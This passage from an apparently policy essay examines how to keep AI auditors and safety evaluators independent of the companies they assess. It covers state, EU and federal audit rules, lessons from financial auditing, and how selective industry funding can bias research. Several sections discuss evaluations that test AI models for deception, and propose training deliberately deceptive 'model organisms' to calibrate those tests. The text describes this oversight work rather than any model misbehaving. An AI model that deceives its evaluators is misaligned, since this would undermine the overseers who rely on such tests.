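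The second law, SB 813, creates an official status for independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text. The agency must develop criteria for granting this status by January 2028. It must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest, operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses, and reaches its conclusions without that company's control. The company can pay market rates, but not fees that depend on the results. Each organisation must report yearly on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending the status, for example because of a conflict of interest or a misleading application.

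METR relies on free access to companies' models, so it would be a test case for the rule on operational dependence. The agency could treat the access that every evaluator needs as normal but object to free tokens that METR uses for its own engineering.

Companies don't have to use these organisations, but an audit may help them in court. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the court can consider that the company had an audit under an official standard, although this doesn't decide the case. A company that buys an audit as a legal defence has a reason to choose a lenient auditor. The agency must also include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that help to identify standards. These engineers know the technology well, but their employers will benefit if the standards are easy to meet.

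Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If California later makes audits mandatory, it will already have a register of auditors.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut is starting with a voluntary scheme. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification organisations, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Kalkar and colleagues write that these organisations will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. The pilot lasts four years, and companies can earn seals of approval, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*.

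Companies that expect to fail can stay out of the pilot, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about AI products in general. Approved organisations may also compete for clients. If four are strict and one is lenient, the lenient one could attract most of the business and issue most of the seals. The law requires a research institute to evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. That evaluation would be much more useful if independent experts re-tested a random sample of approved systems, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

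### The EU code of practice

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. In the chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this if a model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any.

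The code's test of independence is close to SB 813's, but it also covers financial dependence on the company. An evaluator could probably accept a fee, as long as it could afford to lose the client. A company that leaves the code or ignores this promise doesn't automatically break the law, but it has to show by other means that it manages the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum in Illinois.

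### The federal bill and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act would set up a stricter federal system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Kalkar and colleagues list it among proposed laws, and LegiScan's record of the bill, *US HB9925*, shows it with the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two levels of checks. Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit similar to the one in Illinois. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would be in the second group.

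The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The Illinois auditor would only check that the company followed its own framework. The verifier's assessment would be more useful but would require far more judgement, so the verifier's independence would matter more.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The bill leaves the details to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and on reporting sources of income. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if a change compromised the verifier's independence. The verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and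 recommended a suitable fix that the company failed to make.

The threat of losing a licence, much like the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, gives verifiers a reason to be accurate, but it could also make them defensive. A verifier that recommends fifty fixes is more likely to have mentioned the one that later matters, but the company may find it hard to tell which are urgent.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, very large developers could still choose any licensed verifier, and each report would go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, every six months. The developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw the findings, but it could still replace a critical verifier. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a central pool would remove that threat.

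Developers would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company that went a year without its audit could owe $365 million for that violation, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

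The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and its sponsors name the Illinois law as one of its targets. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, companies might never be audited under the Illinois law. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for establishing the office that would license the verifiers in only one line of its definitions. Federal law could then replace a working state system with an office that lacked the staff to do the same job.

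| | Who counts as independent | Who pays | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | The company, whatever the result | The company faces a penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California AB 1405 | No relationship likely to impair judgement, no auditing of one's own work, limits on recent employees | Allows reasonable pay | The auditor can lose its registration |
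| California SB 813 | No operational or management dependence, and freedom from the company's control | The company may pay market rates, whatever the result | The organisation can lose its official status |
| EU code | No financial, operational or management dependence | The company may pay if this doesn't make the evaluator dependent | None under the code itself, but the Commission can enforce the AI Act |
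| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No financial interest for auditors, and independence from the AI industry for verifiers | The company hires both | The company faces up to $1 million a day, and the verifier can lose its licence |

The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. Donald Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but a company that hired a friendly auditor would not break the law. The accord may still be useful before 2028, because a company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor will find it embarrassing not to.

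### Rules for financial auditors

Financial auditors have worked under stricter versions of these rules for years. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors from selling services such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems to the listed companies they audit. The partner who leads an audit has to hand it over after five years, but the company can keep the same firm.

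The EU goes further for listed companies, banks and insurers. They generally have to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer. Fees for any other services the auditor is allowed to sell them can't exceed 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. If one client provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for three years in a row, the firm has to discuss this with the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. If the share stays above 15%, the firm can't keep auditing that client indefinitely.

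A 15% limit on the share of income from any one client would greatly reduce the pressure on an AI evaluator. If the evaluator saw a 10% chance of losing a client over an unfavourable report, its expected loss would be at most 1.5% of its income. But an evaluator paid only by the five or so companies in the FRONTIER Act's top group could not meet the limit, because with five clients at least one must provide 20% or more of its income. It would need other clients, donors or public money.

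### Whether the rules improved audits

The evidence for making companies change audit firms is weak. Since 1975, Italy has required listed companies to switch firms after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that outgoing firms charged about 7% more than normal in their final year. New firms charged about 16% less than normal in their first year but more than normal later. The quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Earnings quality is an indirect measure of audit quality, but the pattern suggests that new auditors need time to learn a client's business. A new AI evaluator would likewise need time to learn a company's models and training methods.

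The evidence against selling other services is also mixed. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed companies from before the Sarbanes-Oxley ban. They found that auditors who earned more from other services were not significantly less likely to warn that a company might fail. The researchers suggest that auditors feared losing their reputation or being sued. This result is less reassuring for AI, where evaluators may have less to fear because few people have successfully sued one and outsiders can rarely check their work.

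The evidence for inspecting auditors is stronger. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the act. The firms that left had been worse on average, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from their next auditor. Other parts of the act, not only the inspections, may have driven firms out.

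The evidence from Gujarat is similar. Compulsory rotation didn't prevent false readings there, while a package that included re-checks made auditors much more accurate. Illinois has nobody to inspect AI auditors, and California mostly relies on complaints. Regular inspections would improve either law more than compulsory rotation would.

### Proposed assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would cover most of these gaps. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Cooling-off periods would apply to people moving between AI companies and auditors. The paper also proposes a body, modelled on the accounting board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't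 make them depend on their clients.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
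- Levels 3 and 4 would require auditors to take even less on trust, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

Suppose the imagined group is testing an AI company's model for deception and asks the company whether customers use the same model. In a level 1 audit, the group may have to accept the company's answer. At level 4, it could establish that the company wasn't lying.

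An assurance level describes how thoroughly an auditor checked, not whether the auditor was independent. Even an independent auditor can produce only weak evidence if it has poor access, and an auditor with excellent access may be afraid to report what it finds. The Illinois law gives auditors the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work but sets no assurance level, so two companies could both comply even if one audit was much more thorough than the other. Naming the level in each published report would let readers see the difference.

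Yearly audits may also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the assumptions it relies on and to expire when one of them no longer holds, for example after a major change to the model. Under the Illinois law, a company that released a new model a month after its audit could wait almost a year for its next audit.

The paper has dozens of authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work and influence if audits became compulsory. But the proposals would also impose costs on auditors, so they wouldn't purely benefit these organisations.

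### Strict rules and scarce skills

The strongest practical objection to these rules is that they could disqualify most of the people who can audit AI systems. Much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside AI companies, and Brundage himself used to work at OpenAI.

The effect depends on how legislators write the rule. Suppose 100 people have the skills to audit a frontier model. Sixty of them have worked at one of five AI companies, 12 at each, and six from each company left within the past year.

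| Rule | People who could audit a given company |
|---|---|
| No one who worked at that company in the past year | 94 |
| No one who has ever worked at that company | 88 |
| No one who worked at any of the five in the past year | 70 |
| No one who has ever worked at any of the five | 40 |

California's rule resembles the first one and would exclude few people. The federal bill's requirement of independence from the whole industry could resemble the last one if officials applied it to individual staff. It would also exclude people who know how several companies work and can compare them.

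Rules against owning shares in an audited company would probably exclude fewer experts than rules against having worked there, since former employees can sell their shares. Lockups may delay these sales for people who have recently left Anthropic. In the meantime, they could audit other companies, although a report that damaged a rival might raise the value of their Anthropic shares.

The accounting firms that left the market after 2002 were worse than average, so losing them probably did little harm. A ban on former AI company staff could instead remove some of the best auditors, so the accounting evidence doesn't settle whether strict independence rules would harm AI auditing. A shortage of auditors could also weaken the rules, because the EU code lets a company go without an independent evaluator if it can't find a qualified one. If officials define independence too strictly, more companies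 will be able to use that exception.

Legislators could reduce the problem by starting with the first rule in the table and a ban on owning shares in the audited company, then adding longer cooling-off periods as more people learn to do the work. Audit teams could also interview recent employees without letting them write the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different skills could work together or subcontract parts of an audit. This would let a small team without conflicts of interest lead the work and hire specialists for the parts it can't do.

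## Why formal independence can fail

A research group can meet every legal requirement for independence and still belong to a field whose conclusions suit the companies that fund it. This can happen without anyone breaking a contract or changing a result. A funder can give more money to researchers whose methods already tend to produce the answers it wants, and researchers can avoid topics they expect a funder to dislike.

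### Choosing researchers by their methods

Suppose 100 groups test AI models for deception, and each publishes one study a year. Fifty of them hold long conversations with the models and find deception in 80% of their studies. The other fifty ask single blunt questions and find it in 20%. The share of all studies that find deception is:

*(50 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.20) ÷ 100 = 50%*

An AI company then gives the single-question groups enough money to double their output:

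*(50 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.20) ÷ 150 = 40%*

If the company pays for five times the original output, the share falls further:

*(50 × 0.80 + 250 × 0.20) ÷ 300 = 30%*

Every group gets the same results as before, and each may have preregistered its studies and kept full control over publication. But a legislator who counted the studies would think the evidence of deception had weakened. A foundation that worries about deception could instead raise the figure to 60% by doubling the output of the long-conversation groups. Neither change shows which method is better. A reviewer could avoid this distortion by reporting the two methods separately, because their rates stay at 80% and 20% however many studies each group publishes.

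Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, modelled how this kind of bias builds up over time. They simulated 20 scientists who compare a drug with no treatment. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. In each round, every scientist runs trials of whichever option they think is better, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs.

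The scientists differ in how many trials they run and in their methods, some of which make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally one leaves and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The newcomer is more likely to copy a scientist who runs more trials. A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success by more than a set margin.

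In a simulation, even modest company funding made scientists less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made it less likely still. The scientists never took the money into account when they formed their beliefs. The company influenced the field by paying for more trials by scientists whose methods tended to produce results that suited it, and those scientists then trained more of the next generation. When everyone used the same method, the company could not favour one method over another, so its money had no effect.

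The same thing could happen in the deception example. If single-question groups published five times as much as the others, and 100 new groups copied each method in proportion to how much its users published, about 83 of them would ask single questions. If the company kept funding every single-question group at the same rate, only about 22% of studies would find deception.

Holman and Bruner based the model on research into drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, suggested in 1979 that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent deaths, but warned that the drugs could make some patients worse. His team tested whether patients survived on the drugs, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, checked whether a drug reduced irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies mostly funded the quicker method. They cancelled their contracts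 with one researcher, Winkle, after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously.

Morganroth later wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels for the US drug regulator. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Estimates of the deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had recommended much the same methods before he worked with the companies, so he could honestly say that their money had not changed his views.

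Holman and Bruner also considered a 2014 guide to accepting industry money, which recommended protection for whistleblowers, varied funding, freedom to publish and oversight by a third party. They don't object to any of this advice, but even if a field followed all of it, companies could still bias the field by choosing whom to fund.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no company could know in advance how each scientist's studies would turn out. In their simulation, the company learned from the results of the scientists it funded and became more likely to fund those who produced findings it liked. The company could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the right answer, and when their methods differed widely, it could lead them to agree on the wrong one.

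The company in this simulation makes half its funding decisions at random to avoid committing too early to scientists who were merely lucky. A real company looking for favourable researchers might also fund some critics along the way, so a few grants to critics are weak evidence that it isn't favouring anyone.

Both models show that selective funding can bias a field, but they can't show how often it does. Selective funding could explain why industry-sponsored drug studies favour their sponsors even after researchers allow for weaknesses in method, but so could weak comparison drugs or unpublished results.

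AI evaluation seems to meet the conditions for this kind of bias. Evaluators disagree about methods, groups that publish more attract more staff and donors, and companies can choose which groups to give money, computing power or early access to models.

### What researchers avoid

Researchers may also change their plans before a funder makes any selection. The best-documented case involves American scientists who studied sexual behaviour and drug use with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

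In July 2003, Republican congressman Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That October, a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed every grant on the list, defended them all and cancelled none.

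Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and then surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. About half (51%) said they had since removed potentially controversial words, such as "gay" and "needle-exchange", from their grant applications. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". About a quarter (24%) had dropped studies (17%) or reframed them to seem less sensitive (7%). Four had changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy, and one of these left academic research.

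More than half of the respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they expected self-censorship to keep them funded. They also had few alternatives, because only federal grants could support the large projects they wanted to run. About 10% said the controversy had strengthened their commitment to their research, but they censored themselves too.

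Kempner acknowledges that the survey can't prove that the controversy caused these changes. Respondents were recalling decisions from up to three years earlier, and they had won and lost other grants since. She also didn't survey similar scientists who weren't on the list. If none of the 80 people who didn't reply had dropped or reframed a study, the true share would be about 12%, and if all of them had, it would be about 62%. Some people may have replied because they were angry, while three declined because they feared the data might be subpoenaed.

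In an earlier study, *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner, Perlis and Merz also used interviews to examine how public criticism affects scientists' choice of topics. According to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*, they held 10 pilot interviews and 41 longer ones with researchers in seven fields at prestigious American universities. Interviews like these are good for learning how researchers censor themselves, but a small sample from leading departments can't show how common self-censorship is.

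The NIH case differs from company funding because the threat came from politicians and the funder publicly supported the researchers. It is still worrying for AI safety research because many of these scientists changed what they studied even though they kept their grants. The expected cost of an unwelcome finding can rise even when nobody loses money, because researchers think a loss has become more likely.

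Self-censorship is also hard to detect from grant records. Because researchers had removed the sensitive words, Kempner could not use the NIH's grant database to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen. If AI researchers wrote "reliability" instead of "deception" in their applications, a list of their grants would be just as misleading.

### Evidence on research agendas

Companies also influence research through the topics they choose to fund. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of this influence from many fields. In 19 of them, companies tended to favour research on products, processes or activities they could market, according to the team's university (University of Sydney, 2018).

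*Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology*, a paper on cancer conferences, summarises the other studies. Seven used companies' internal records and uncovered tactics for steering whole areas of research towards topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. Ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who mostly recognised that sponsorship could influence their goals.

The internal records are the strongest of this evidence because they show what companies intended. They usually become public only after lawsuits or leaks, so they probably overrepresent the worst behaviour. Surveys, by contrast, may understate outside influence. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, a study of who sets the agenda in biomedical research, warns that researchers may overlook such influence on their own work. It also cites studies that found commercial ties had not significantly skewed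 academic agendas, so the effect may vary a lot between fields.

A sponsor can also fund good research on other causes of the harm its product does, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial distraction". Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, another cause of lung cancer. In the 1960s the sugar industry funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up plaque, which drew attention away from eating less sugar, according to *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*. Of the food industry projects in a study cited by *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. How far such choices skew a field depends on how much other money there is and what it pays for.

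Technology companies have also funded research that focuses on their users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a Facebook study that argued users contributed more to polarisation than its algorithm did. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. Such labels may be useful, but studying them is unlikely to produce a case for redesigning the platform.

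Charitable funders can have a similar effect. Scott, Bunce and Wright, who interviewed journalists at non-profit news organisations and the foundations that support them, found that foundations did not try to dictate what articles said, but their funding encouraged journalists to produce more long-form coverage of the foundations' preferred themes and to spend more time on work other than reporting.

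For AI, Delaney, Guest and Williams made an early attempt to identify neglected topics in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They reviewed safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since 2022 and considered what reasons the companies had to pursue each kind of work. They identified three areas in which the companies had published little or nothing and seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to do so:

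- Model organisms of misalignment, which are AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour
- The safety of many AI systems interacting with each other
- New kinds of AI system designed to be safe from the start

These findings are now more useful as history than as a guide to current gaps. Anthropic has since published more work on deliberately misbehaving models, so the forecast was too pessimistic about that topic. Published papers are also an imperfect measure, because companies keep some safety research private. But the method is worth repeating, since counting recent papers and analyzing companies' incentives would help independent funders identify the work companies are least likely to pay for.

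### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta's research on the 2020 US election is a good test of formal independence because the academics involved took many precautions. They accepted no money from Meta for themselves, preregistered their studies and had the final say over how to interpret the results. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years, attending more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewing people on both sides.

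Wagner called the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, but he concluded that the project should not be a model for later collaborations because Meta decided what the academics could do. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, asked him to compare the project with his criteria for independent research on social media. Under these criteria, researchers should not rely entirely on the company for funding, and they should have the raw data. They should also be able to learn from people inside the company how the platform works, and guide the order of the work.

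The project failed the first two of these tests. Meta paid for the research, and the academics never had users' raw data on their own computers. They could watch Meta's researchers run analyses and could check the code, but they couldn't explore the data freely.

The academics learned a lot about how Meta works, though perhaps only by asking the right questions. For one study, they wanted data on which users followed each other, but Meta refused to provide it at the individual level. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another paper in the project was using. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

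Meta also influenced which results came out first. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments that changed what users saw. They told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The first four papers came out in 2023, and many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Starting with the experiments also made practical sense, because they were easier to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal. The academics agreed to the order.

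The academics' side has described the arrangement more favourably. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* states that the researchers had "no-strings-attached access" and had agreed from the start to publish whatever they found without interference from Meta. Wagner's account largely supports the claim about publication. When Meta wanted to release a statement by its executive Nick Clegg before the papers appeared, the two lead academics objected and the company waited.

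The claim about access is hard to reconcile with what Wagner saw, because Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and would not let the academics design new changes to the platform. Under such limits, researchers who are free to publish every result may still be unable to study the most important question. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* also argues that relying on a platform's own categories for classifying content makes findings harder to replicate.

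Joshua Tucker, one of the two lead academics, has since written about experiments that researchers can run without a platform's help. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains that companies rarely agree to collaborate on experiments. AI researchers can similarly work without a company's permission by running open-weight models, which developers publish for download, on their own computers. However, these usually don't include a company's newest internal model.

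### Remedies for selective funding

An independent funder can worsen the effects of selective funding if it rewards the groups that publish the most. In the earlier example, a company has doubled the output of the single-question groups, so 40% of studies find deception. A foundation now offers to pay for 50 more studies.

| How the foundation chooses | Extra studies with long conversations | Extra studies with single questions | Share of all studies that find deception |
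|---|---|---|---|
| The groups that publish most | 0 | 50 | 35% |
| A lottery among all 100 groups | About 25 | About 25 | About 43% |
| Money set aside for long conversations | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Holman and Bruner found the same problem when they added a public funder to their simulation. The funder made the community less reliable when it rewarded the most productive scientists, because some were productive only thanks to the company. The community became significantly more reliable if the funder ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity. In the example, a foundation that ignored company-funded studies would see 100 equally productive groups and would do about as well as the lottery.

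A public funder can ignore company-funded work only if it can identify that work. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that it could, because disclosures of financial interests are often poor. Epoch AI's contract kept OpenAI's support for FrontierMath secret for about six weeks. Free access to models can be even harder to spot than payments. A funder could require applicants to list their support from companies, including computing power and model access, but it would still rely on them to list everything.

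A lottery doesn't need this information. In the simulations by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, scientists always reached the right answer when the only funder chose at random. When a company also funded research, agreement took longer, and in some runs the scientists never fully agreed. Random funding therefore weakened the company's influence without eliminating it. The study didn't test a funder that rewarded productivity in the same model, so it doesn't directly compare that approach with a lottery.

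Most proposed lotteries first remove weak applications and then draw winners from the rest. If reviewers judged quality by the number of past publications, the company's influence would return at that stage. They should instead ask whether the study's design could detect the problem. A lottery also suits small projects better than an organisation like METR, which needs to know that it can pay its staff next year. Finally, a lottery can only choose among submitted proposals, so it can't fund a study that researchers were too nervous to propose.

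Funders can also give researchers unrestricted money instead of choosing projects. The researchers then choose their own questions, but the funder still chooses the researchers. A company that gave unrestricted grants to the fifty single-question groups would cause the same fall in the share of studies that find deception. To prevent this, the funder would also have to let someone else choose the recipients, as in a pooled fund, and the fund's committee would have to avoid rewarding output for its own sake.

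Long grants are more useful against self-censorship. If a foundation funds a group for ten years and announces at the start that it will never renew the grant, the group's findings cannot affect the foundation's decision. The NIH researchers' experience suggests that job security matters, since two of the four who changed careers moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries. But, as with a spend-down fund, the group will eventually need a new funder, who may take its past findings into account. A long grant also makes the original choice of group more important, because the funder's favourite can publish for a decade.

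Money set aside for critics did best in the table, but the cost would rise with the company's spending. If the company paid for five times the single-question groups' original output, bringing the share back to 50% would take another 200 long-conversation studies. The fund would also have to define critics by the questions they ask or the methods they use, because requiring critical conclusions would reward exaggeration. For example, it could pay a group that uses a different method to retest any major safety claim.

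### The case for letting funders choose

Funders have limited money and must choose what to support, and a well-informed funder may choose better than a lottery. A field progresses partly by giving more money to methods that work. If researchers who test models with long conversations often mistake harmless errors for deception, the true rate of deception might be closer to 30% than to 50%. Setting money aside for groups that use long conversations would then move the field away from the truth. The example can't show which rate is closer, because it includes no independent measure of which models deceive people.

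Even the drug companies had a respectable reason to prefer counting irregular heartbeats. Testing whether a heart drug prevented deaths took years and cost far more, and the companies could argue that patients needed treatment sooner. Their mistake became clear only when researchers measured deaths in a trial. Many scientists with industry funding helped to lead that trial, which suggests that selective funding had not made them unwilling to find out whether the drugs saved lives.

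A funder's choice is therefore easier to trust if it rests on a test of the method. To test methods for detecting deception, researchers could train some models to deceive users in known ways, leave others honest, and have each group test them without knowing which were which. A method would be too lenient if it missed most of the deceptive models and too harsh if it flagged many of the honest ones. The funder could then support the more accurate method without considering whether it liked the answers.

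This test would have limits, because a model that researchers trained to deceive may behave differently from one that learned to do so by accident. Researchers would also have to repeat it as models changed. But it relies on models trained to misbehave, a topic that Delaney, Guest and Williams thought companies had little reason to study. An independent funder that wants to choose well could start by paying for these tests and sharing the results with other funders.
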